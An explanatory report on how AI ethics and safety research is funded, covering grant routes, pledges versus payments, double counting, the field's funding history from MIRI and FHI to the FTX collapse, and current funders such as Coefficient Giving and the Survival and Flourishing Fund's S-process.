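# How AI ethics research and AI hazard monitoring are funded

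## What is being funded, and how does the money reach it?

Charitable foundations, wealthy individuals, governments and AI companies pay for research on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence and for tracking its dangers. One organisation often draws on several of these sources. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, lists gifts from individuals, foundation grants, pooled funds, money from the British government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models free of charge.

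The funding total depends on which work is included and at what stage the money is counted. The same dollar can appear in a press release, a year later in a grants database, and later still in a researcher's salary. It can also appear in two databases at once.

### Four kinds of spending, and where they overlap

AI ethics research is the study of the moral and social effects of AI, such as bias, privacy, labour and rights. A well-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face-analysis systems on photographs balanced by gender and skin type. The systems got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in up to 34.7% of cases, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

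AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or loss of human control. In September 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, released GlossoGen, an open-source platform for studying the languages that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) develop to communicate with each other. GlossoGen is meant to keep this communication open to human monitoring, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from an online grants platform.

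Hazard monitoring means finding, measuring and tracking dangers from AI through model tests, audits and incident records. An example is the Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Why donate?* describes as a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Capabilities spending is money spent on making AI systems more powerful. The clearest example is training a new flagship model. The money pays for staff and for capital expenditure, meaning lasting assets, which here are mostly data centres and chips. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That figure is only a rough guide to capabilities spending, because it includes the cost of running models for customers and excludes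 spending covered by revenue.

These four overlap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four types of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Software sorts news reports from around the world by these definitions, so the same database can include a hiring tool that breaches labour law and a malfunction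 that cuts off a city's power. There is therefore no good way to classify the foundation's money as funding for either ethics or safety.

Safety research also overlaps with capabilities research. METR's research has mostly measured what AI agents can do, and developers can use such measurements to improve their products as easily as regulators can use them to spot dangers. The OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, describes model safety as whether systems are truthful, reliable and aligned with human intent, all of which customers will pay for. His "AI resilience" programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, covers model safety, cybersecurity, defence against engineered pandemics, and research on how AI affects young people. Counting all four as AI safety funding gives a much larger total than counting only model safety.

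Donors sort themselves to some extent by motive. Catastrophic-risk funders aim mainly to prevent very large-scale disasters, while public-interest funders treat AI mainly as a matter of rights, fairness, democracy or work. Both may pay for the same test of the same model.

### The routes

For each route two questions matter: who chooses the work, and who can stop the payment. The formal answers are these.

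| Route | How it works | Who chooses the work | Who can stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General grant | A funder supports an organisation as a whole | The organisation | The funder, before a later instalment or at renewal |
| Restricted grant | A funder pays for a stated project | Funder and recipient, in advance | The funder, if the recipient breaks the terms |
| Regranting | An intermediary passes on a donor's money as smaller grants | The intermediary, or experts it selects | The intermediary on each grant; the donor by not topping up |
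| Donor advice | An adviser researches options and recommends grants | The donor, guided by the adviser | The donor |
| Government appropriation | A legislature votes money to an agency | The agency, within the purpose set by law | The legislature at the next budget; the agency on single awards |
| Company's own budget | An AI company pays its own staff or outside projects | The company's managers | The same managers |
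| Corporate gift to a university | A company pays a university for a researcher's work | The researcher, within the company's terms | The company, by not renewing |
| Free computing | A provider gives access to chips or models | The researcher proposes, the provider approves | The provider, by closing the account |
| Evaluation fee | A client pays an outside body to test a model | Client and evaluator, by contract | The client |
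| Shares held by a foundation | The foundation sells shares or collects dividends, then makes grants | The foundation's board | The board; a fall in the share price shrinks the sum |

Few grants are purely general or purely restricted. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $150,000 over twelve months in 2026 as "core support", the usual term for unrestricted money, but the grant is for one programme, a series of dialogues among scientists on reducing AI risks. A funder may also restrict what recipients do with their results instead of what they research. In a joint call for proposals in 2026, Google's philanthropic arm required its recipients to release any code under an open licence within three months of creating it. Applicants who refused those terms could still get money from the other funders in the call, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's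 *Google Funding Conditions*.

A funder has the most power to stop a payment between announcing a grant and transferring the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for a few large donors, announced its recommendations on September 30, 2026. On October 3 it withdrew one of them because it objected to public statements the recipient had made. Manifund notes that the recipient had already received a quicker grant from the same fund.

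In regranting, a funder lets someone closer to the work choose what to fund. Manifund gives each of its regrantors, who are AI safety experts, an independent budget. They recommend grants, which Manifund reviews and pays, according to a copy of its programme page held by Longterm Wiki. In August 2023 four people gave $143,000 this way to start a research group, Timaeus. It eventually merged with a larger venture, Resolution, which won a $160 million grant. This example comes from Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a donation appeal that highlights early successes, so it is a poor guide to how a typical regrant turns out.

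A donor adviser has less formal power. Longview Philanthropy, which designs giving strategies for rich donors, said it directed over $75 million in 2025 across all its causes, but it moves most of its money through recommendations, which the donor can reject. With a donor-advised fund, the donor pays into an account at a sponsoring charity and takes the tax deduction. The charity then legally controls the money, and the donor can only recommend recipients. JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026) describes this arrangement in a report on Elon Musk's foundation.

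Public money reaches researchers through agencies. AI Forge, a joint programme of the American research agencies DARPA and NSF, offers universities about $1.5 million over one year for work on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Governments also run AI safety institutes, which test advanced models or fund research on their risks, and these institutes pay for outside help. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and so has an interest in finding gaps for philanthropy to fill, argues that the American, British and European institutes need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. It made five grants in the first half of 2026 to fill such gaps. A test that a government orders may therefore be paid for partly with private money.

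Inside an AI company, the same people allocate resources to safety research and to capabilities, and they can move staff and chips between the two without telling anyone. Companies also fund outside work. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company awarded grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience, keeping a promise it had made in April.

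Corporate money for universities usually comes through a competition. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, chose one group of projects from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists teams at Morgan State University, the University of Illinois and the University of Toronto among the winners. The researchers proposed the projects, but within limits the fund had set. Mercor, a company with a platform of paid experts, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026 on narrower terms. Part of an award may consist of those experts' time, and startups that sell AI training data may not apply. Some organizations refuse corporate donations. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has done so since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki.

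Free computing works more like a restricted grant than a gift of equipment. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, lets researchers use its cluster of chips without a cap on hours. But CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* limits them to projects the centre has approved in advance, and its staff must agree to any collaborators beyond the first four. Donated computing is also hard to price. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Providing that computing may cost Nvidia a quite different amount, and researchers cannot use it to cover living expenses such as rent.

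A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models or safeguards, may charge for the work, and the client then helps decide what the evaluator tests. METR's contract to give the European AI Office technical advice on assessing loss-of-control risks is a small public-sector example. METR accepts no compensation for assessing AI companies, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR still depends on the companies for access, which they can withdraw. An evaluator depends on the company even more in an embedded evaluation, where outside staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Whether this dependence affects the findings is a separate and harder question.

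Funding held as shares is the slowest to reach grantees. The OpenAI Foundation ended 2025 with about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in the company's equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. It awarded about $41 million that year, or one dollar for every four thousand it held at the end. Both figures come from a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair because the company finished its restructuring only in October, but it shows that the size of a holding is a poor guide to a year's grants. American tax rules generally make private foundations pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, but the Times notes that the OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation. Anthropic plans something similar with 5% of its shares, if its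 stockholders approve. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says donations might come from selling shares or perhaps, later on, from dividends.

### Pledges, grants and money spent

A pledge is a public promise of money, which may carry conditions, stretch over years or never be paid. A grant is a decision to give a set sum to a particular recipient, normally under a signed agreement. Money counts as spent once it has left the funder's account or, on a stricter definition, once the recipient has paid it out for wages or computing. Published figures rarely use the stricter definition.

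Pledged money may be spread over several years, depend on other donors, or never arrive. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million for AI safety over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. The investor Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons, on condition that other donors match it. The Navigation Fund, a foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund concludes that the money seems never to have been provided, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

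The OpenAI Foundation's figures show how much commitments, approved grants and payments can differ. At the end of 2025, the foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience without saying how quickly it would pay, the Associated Press (2025) reported. By late September 2026, it had announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. By early December, it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Both the $25 billion and the $200 million are accurate, but they measure different stages, and both include money for medical research and other causes as well as AI safety.

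Funders sometimes award all the money they pledge. The OpenAI Foundation launched a $50 million fund for community organisations in September 2025, gave $40.5 million of it to 208 groups that December and later awarded the remaining $9.5 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

Reported totals can change even after grants are made. Manifund saw the 2025 total for one fund at Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, fall from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because the donor had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Multi-year grants can also distort annual totals, since a database may record the full amount of a three-year grant in the first year.

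### Counting the same money twice

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to an intermediary, which passes on $8 million to research groups and keeps $2 million for staff and running costs. The donor's database lists a $10 million grant, and the intermediary's lists $8 million in grants. Adding the two gives $18 million, although only $10 million entered the field.

One can avoid double counting by adding up all the grants and then subtracting every grant that an organisation made out of another grant on the list. Here, $18 million minus $8 million leaves $10 million, which is what donors gave. It is also correct to count only the $8 million that the research groups received. The $2 million difference paid for choosing and administering the grants. If one of the research groups then gives $1 million to a university, the sum of all the grants rises to $19 million, but the other two totals do not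 change.

Real funding chains are harder to trace because money from several donors mixes in one account. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and had given away $9.15 million by November 1, 2026. BlueDot has raised $71 million in all, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $9.15 million came from Coefficient. Manifund lists both organisations in its table of funders and warns that some money may appear in more than one row, but it thinks the double counting is too small to change the overall picture substantially. That seems right for 2025, when Coefficient's row shows $409 million and BlueDot had barely begun to make grants. The overlap will grow as more donors give through intermediaries.

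## Who paid first, and how did the field grow up to 2023?

A handful of donors who had made their money in technology were the first to fund AI safety research. In July 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. In its tax filings up to 2006, the institute stated that it aimed to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its first donors were therefore funding an attempt to build advanced AI as well as research on making it safe. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began to focus on the dangers of such systems in about 2005.

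Peter Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal, became a key donor sometime between 2004 and 2009, according to Timelines Wiki. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists total contributions of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 from Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. Even if the Thiel Foundation gave the full amount within five years, that would be about $325,000 a year, enough for a few salaries. Tallinn spread his money more widely. He cofounded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, gave to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was an early backer of OpenAI, Fortune (2020) reported.

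The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a few colleagues to study humanity's long-term prospects (Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by one of those colleagues, lists the sums. The Oxford school that Martin had endowed gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or less than £200,000 a year, and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for a study of whether insurers' shared catastrophe models could bring down the whole industry. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. These sums total a little over £4 million for FHI's first decade.

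A shortage of money affected what FHI studied. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took academic grants for topics they considered less important because they needed the money. An EU project on human enhancement occupied much of their time from 2006 to 2008. AI became a main research topic only around 2011, after the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk had begun to outgrow the rest. He published it as *Superintelligence* in 2014. Sandberg is writing about his own institute and admits he is biased, but his complaint about the grants is specific, and someone at FHI had already made it while the institute was still looking for donors.

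### Universities and the 2015 grants

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has an endowment, so its funding doesn't need to be renewed. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz set up a panel on AI's long-term future in 2008–09, while he was president of the main American association of AI researchers. According to AI100, the panel's questions proved too large for one study, so he proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the programme as endowed for as long as Stanford exists. A standing committee recruits a new panel of experts every five years, and no panel has to please a donor to get the next one funded.

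The first panel reported in 2016. It found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, but concluded that society was spending too little on studying AI's social effects. Bostrom's readers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where money should go.

Elon Musk was one of the early funders. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, calling for work on keeping AI beneficial. Musk then committed $10 million. CSER, the Cambridge centre, announced that most of it was for technical research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics (CSER, 2015). Ough calls this the first major funding for AI safety. It was large for the time, exceeding everything on Sandberg's list of gifts to FHI over ten years.

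FLI offered about $6 million of the money in an open competition, received nearly 300 applications and chose 37 teams. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, puts the planned awards at about $7 million. The rest came from the Open Philanthropy Project, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy staff had read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later cofounded Anthropic, and thought $6 million would leave good proposals without funding. They sat in on the final panel meeting, and Open Philanthropy then gave $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

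That grant also got around a condition on Musk's money, which had to be paid out in equal parts of $2 million a year over three years. A one-year grant used up part of the first year's money and left the same amount idle in the second and third years, so FLI couldn't spend its whole budget on a mix of short and long projects. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy's money carried no such restriction, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread short projects over a longer period.

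The awards included $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge and $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Other teams worked on machines that learn what people prefer, explaining AI decisions, and the economic effects of AI. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total.

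GiveWell was pleased with the results but also reported faults. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants thought that amount hardly justified the paperwork. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds, perhaps for this reason. GiveWell suspected that this was partly why so few projects dealt with deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. The field was small enough that funders and applicants knew each other well. MIRI, for example, submitted two proposals, and its former executive director was by then a research analyst at GiveWell.

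In December 2015, a more conventional funder, the British research foundation the Leverhulme Trust, gave £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based at Cambridge with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015). The money was to last ten years (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, 2015), an average of £1 million a year for groups at four universities. The budget was modest, but far more secure than any funding FHI had in its early years.

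### Separate donors for ethics and safety

In 2015 one competition could still support research on superintelligence, jobs and weapons. Two announcements in early 2017 show donors beginning to specialise.

The first came on January 10, when a group of donors announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. It aimed to apply the humanities and social sciences to AI, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The fund began with $27 million. LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, put in $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, added $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta gave $1 million each, GeekWire reported.

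Later that year the fund awarded its first $7.6 million to nine organisations: the MIT Media Lab, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and seven smaller research efforts around the world. The fund's first subjects were the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. Courts and news feeds already used algorithms, so researchers could study harms to identifiable people.

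In March Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. That single grant was larger than the whole ethics fund. Open Philanthropy, which had made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2015, was mainly giving away the fortune of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

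The donors seem to have split because they already cared about different things. Knight's president wanted people other than technologists to have a say in AI, which was a reason to fund lawyers, social scientists and civil society groups. Open Philanthropy was worried about systems that might arrive within twenty years, so it wanted to be close to the people likely to build them. Nothing in the announcements suggests a quarrel, and the separation was never complete, since the Leverhulme centre, for one, worked on both near and distant problems. But applicants studying biased sentencing software now had good reason to approach different foundations from those studying superintelligence.

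### What $30 million bought at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy agreed to pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took charge of overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) states that the main benefit would come from this partnership, not from the research the grant funded. It also acknowledges that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance AI. Counting the full $30 million as safety funding therefore probably includes a lot of capabilities spending.

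Open Philanthropy expected the organisations that built the most powerful systems to have great influence over whether safety research happened and whether anyone took it seriously. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, clearly fitted that description. It also thought that if AI that could transform society arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked on risk alone. The chance of success might be small, but Open Philanthropy was willing to fund the attempt because the effect could be very large. It found the future of AI hard to predict, so it preferred a relationship it could use in many situations to a research project suited to one.

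Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for analysis of future policy problems and for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. At the end of the three years, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI had become a force for reducing risk and whether its own involvement had tangibly helped.

The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure lets outsiders give Open Philanthropy's judgment less weight, but it doesn't show what a funder without those ties would have decided.

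Within weeks, Benjamin Hoffman (2017) criticised the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counting it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously a respected funder's endorsement as a safety organisation. This argument is hard to dismiss, because Open Philanthropy itself noted that OpenAI had significant other sources of money. The endorsement could still have been worth giving if it gave Open Philanthropy real influence.

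It is hard to establish whether it did. When Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed four remaining directors, including Karnofsky, so he had a significant share of the vote. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter recalled that he had kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also conceded that it is hard to know what a board would have done without a particular member. This account suggests that Karnofsky tried to influence OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI behaved differently as a result.

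As OpenAI grew, critics made a more serious charge, that the company had sped up AI development and added to the hype, leaving everyone less time to prepare. Karnofsky has accepted that faster progress is bad in this respect, other things being equal. How much the grant is to blame for any speedup depends on how badly OpenAI needed the money. The forum commenter thought OpenAI would have existed without it, and the 2017 description of its finances supports that view.

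Open Philanthropy supported the older institutes too, on a smaller scale. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. FHI got £1.6 million that year, and in 2018 donors promised it up to £13.3 million. They committed £6 million up front and set aside the rest for recruiting staff, according to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). FHI grew to about 40 people, but in 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and a large part of the grant remained unspent. The hiring freeze did more damage than any lack of money, and FHI closed in April 2024.

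### Cryptocurrency and the FTX collapse

Cryptocurrency produced the next group of large donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its biggest supporters, including an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2017 and another who gave in 2018 and 2021. Vitalik Buterin, who invented Ethereum, has given MIRI $5.4 million. In 2021 FLI received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million, more than sixty times what Musk had promised it six years earlier.

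In February 2022 the foundation attached to FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, started the Future Fund. By August the fund had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, judging by its grants database. It awarded $5 million to the research company Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine for theoretical work on alignment. Some of the awarded money may never have reached the recipients. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund closed the same month.

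Grantees could lose both money that FTX had promised and money it had already paid. For example, a research group awarded $600,000 might have received half in September and expected the rest in December. If the December payment never came, the group could claim it as a creditor, but its claim to a promised gift would be weaker than a customer's claim to a missing deposit. The people managing the bankruptcy might also ask for the September payment back, even if the group had already spent it on wages.

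American bankruptcy law allows such requests on two main grounds. A bankrupt company's estate can recover many payments made on existing debts in the 90 days before the filing, so that creditors paid during that time don't do better than the others. For FTX, that period began in mid-August 2022. The estate can also recover gifts from the two years before the filing, and often from earlier under state law, if the company made them while insolvent or in order to defraud its creditors. A charity that took the money in good faith has little protection, because it gave the company nothing of value in exchange.

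Many recipients of grants made after mid-August had to return the money. Transformer reports that the collapse hurt nonprofits that had counted on promised grants, and that the estate clawed back others. The damage was uneven. MIRI lists $132,226 from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which is less than 1% of what it lists from Open Philanthropy. A new group whose whole budget came from the Future Fund had no other funding to fall back on.

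A donor's fortune can also shrink without any fraud, in which case charities only have to do without future donations. Jeff Kaufman, a nonprofit director quoted by Transformer, points out that a crash in AI shares wouldn't oblige charities to return donations from legitimately earned wealth.

### New payers in 2023

Before 2023, raising money for AI safety mostly meant appealing to a few rich people and the foundations they had set up. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. In autumn 2023 a group of large American foundations jointly pledged money for AI in the public interest, which gave ethics research wealthier backers than the 2017 fund had offered.

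The companies also began to pay outsiders. In October the Frontier Model Forum announced a safety fund of more than $10 million, and in December OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to academics, nonprofits and independent researchers working on technical safety. Open Philanthropy had earlier agreed to pay OpenAI $10 million a year in return for a role in the company's discussions of safety.

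## Which donors pay for work on catastrophic AI risk, and how do they choose?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still by far the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Its staff research grants and recommend them to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures held about $10 billion in November 2025, according to Observer.

The table compares Coefficient with seven other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures come from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Most of the others come from Manifund's bulletin, and Manifund warns that many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses from public information.

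| Funder | Sum and period | What the sum measures | Number or size of grants | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million in 2025 | Published AI safety grants | 184 from its main AI fund in 2025 | Facebook (Moskovitz and Tuna) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $266 million from 2018 to June 2026 | Money directed to reducing AI risk | — | Several rich donors |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | Planned giving, possibly for all its causes | $100,000 to $15 million each | Its own funds |
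| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million in 2025 | Recommended grants, all causes | 88 | Skype (Jaan Tallinn) |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million in its first round, 2026 | Planned grants | First recommendations due October 2026 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | One AI safety programme, as announced | — | Google (Eric and Wendy Schmidt) |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30 million over three years | Money raised, not money granted | — | Several donors |
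| Long-Term Future Fund | About $6 million a year in the past | Grants | 100 to 200 a year, of $5,000 to $200,000 | Many donors |

The amounts in the second column don't add up to a meaningful total. Lightcone Commons, a platform that the grantmaker Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, pools money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, so some of its $20 million comes from donors in other rows. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that also supports animal welfare and democracy, gave its $100 million figure in a job advertisement. Of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million, about $29 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025). Coefficient's figure is probably too low because it excludes any unpublished AI grants.

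### Staff who look for grantees

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own staff's research. Manifund estimates that about 30 of Coefficient's roughly 70 grantmaking staff work on AI safety. Macroscopic works the same way with about eight employees, and plans to give away up to $100 million in a year. It doesn't reply to most of the proposals it receives, because a team that small can't also read hundreds of applications.

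A grantmaker who seeks out grantees can approach people who would never have applied and help shape a plan before anyone writes it down. The process can also be fast. Resolution, the alignment research group that absorbed Timaeus, went from a first conversation with Coefficient to a confirmed $160 million in six weeks.

The weakness is that the staff have to know the applicant, or know someone who does. This hardly matters at a small foundation, since the applicant can try another. But Coefficient's published AI grants in 2025 came to about twelve times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes, so when its staff misjudge a line of research, few other funders could make up the difference. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has evaluated grants in four of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, makes a similar complaint about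 organisations that pass on other people's money. He thinks they tend to become bureaucratic and cautious, and to make the same mistakes as each other. He was about to work as an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which competes with them, so he isn't a neutral judge. But funders who share friends, conferences and reading lists probably do share some blind spots.

### Open calls

In an open call, the funder picks the subject and anyone may propose a project. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving published a list of technical research areas and said it expected to spend roughly $40 million on them over five months, or more if the applications were good enough. It would consider anything from credits for a commercial AI model to the launch of a new research organisation. Its later *Request for Proposals* covered AI governance and took expressions of interest from individuals and organisations worldwide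 until January 25, 2026.

The Long-Term Future Fund supports people whose projects are too small for Coefficient's staff to seek out, such as an independent researcher who needs six months' salary. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available. Its staff all work part-time and together make up about one full-time post. It had published no grant updates for any period after early 2024, and in April 2026 it announced that it was hiring new leaders. Manifund warns applicants to expect delays. A delay of a few months is a bigger problem for an independent researcher, who may take another job in the meantime, than for a university.

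Open calls reach people the funder doesn't already know, but Habryka, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that applicants have an incentive to pitch aggressively, which often makes the evaluation adversarial. The funder then needs staff who can tell whether a project is as strong as its application suggests. Staff-led funders depend on the same scarce judgment.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives the decision on grants to a temporary panel whose members don't have to agree. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed this method, which the fund describes in *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for "simulation".

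Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund begin by asking for a speculation grant, which is typically up to $400,000 and is made quickly, without waiting for the main round. For the 2026 round, the fund guaranteed consideration only to applicants who had won one. The funders agree on a set of evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. In 2025 there were twelve recommenders, and Jaan Tallinn was the only funder.

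Each recommender reads applications and draws a curve for each applicant, called a marginal utility function, that shows how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curve normally slopes downwards. For example, a group's first $100,000 may pay for its best researcher, and its tenth $100,000 for better office space. The recommenders then meet, argue and redraw their curves.

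The funder also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software uses both sets of curves to simulate the recommenders taking turns to give a little money to whichever applicant they think would use it best, given what that applicant has already received. The funder can adjust the result and has the final say.

Suppose a donor has $600,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally. Each may direct $300,000 in steps of $100,000. The applicants are a laboratory that tests AI models, a training course and a policy institute. Ana and Ben score the first, second and third $100,000 for each applicant as follows.

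| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 6, 2 | 6, 5, 1 |
| Course | 5, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Institute | 4, 2, 0 | 9, 7, 3 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she scores at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the institute, which he scores at 9. On her second turn Ana can choose between the laboratory's second $100,000 (6), the course's first (5) and the institute's second (2), so she picks the laboratory again. Ben picks the institute again (7). A third $100,000 for the laboratory is worth only 2 to Ana, so she gives her last share to the course (5). Ben gives his to the institute (3). The laboratory ends up with $200,000, the course with $100,000 and the institute with $300,000.

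The institute gets the most money even though Ana thought it the weakest of the three, and Ben didn't have to persuade her. If the donor had averaged the two evaluators' scores and spent the $600,000 on the highest averages, each applicant would have received $200,000. Compared with averaging, taking turns favours applicants that one evaluator strongly supports over those that both find acceptable. There is a good case for taking turns when funding research on a problem that no one knows how to solve, since an unusual idea that later turns out to be right may at first convince only one evaluator. However, taking turns will also fund some bad ideas that only one evaluator likes.

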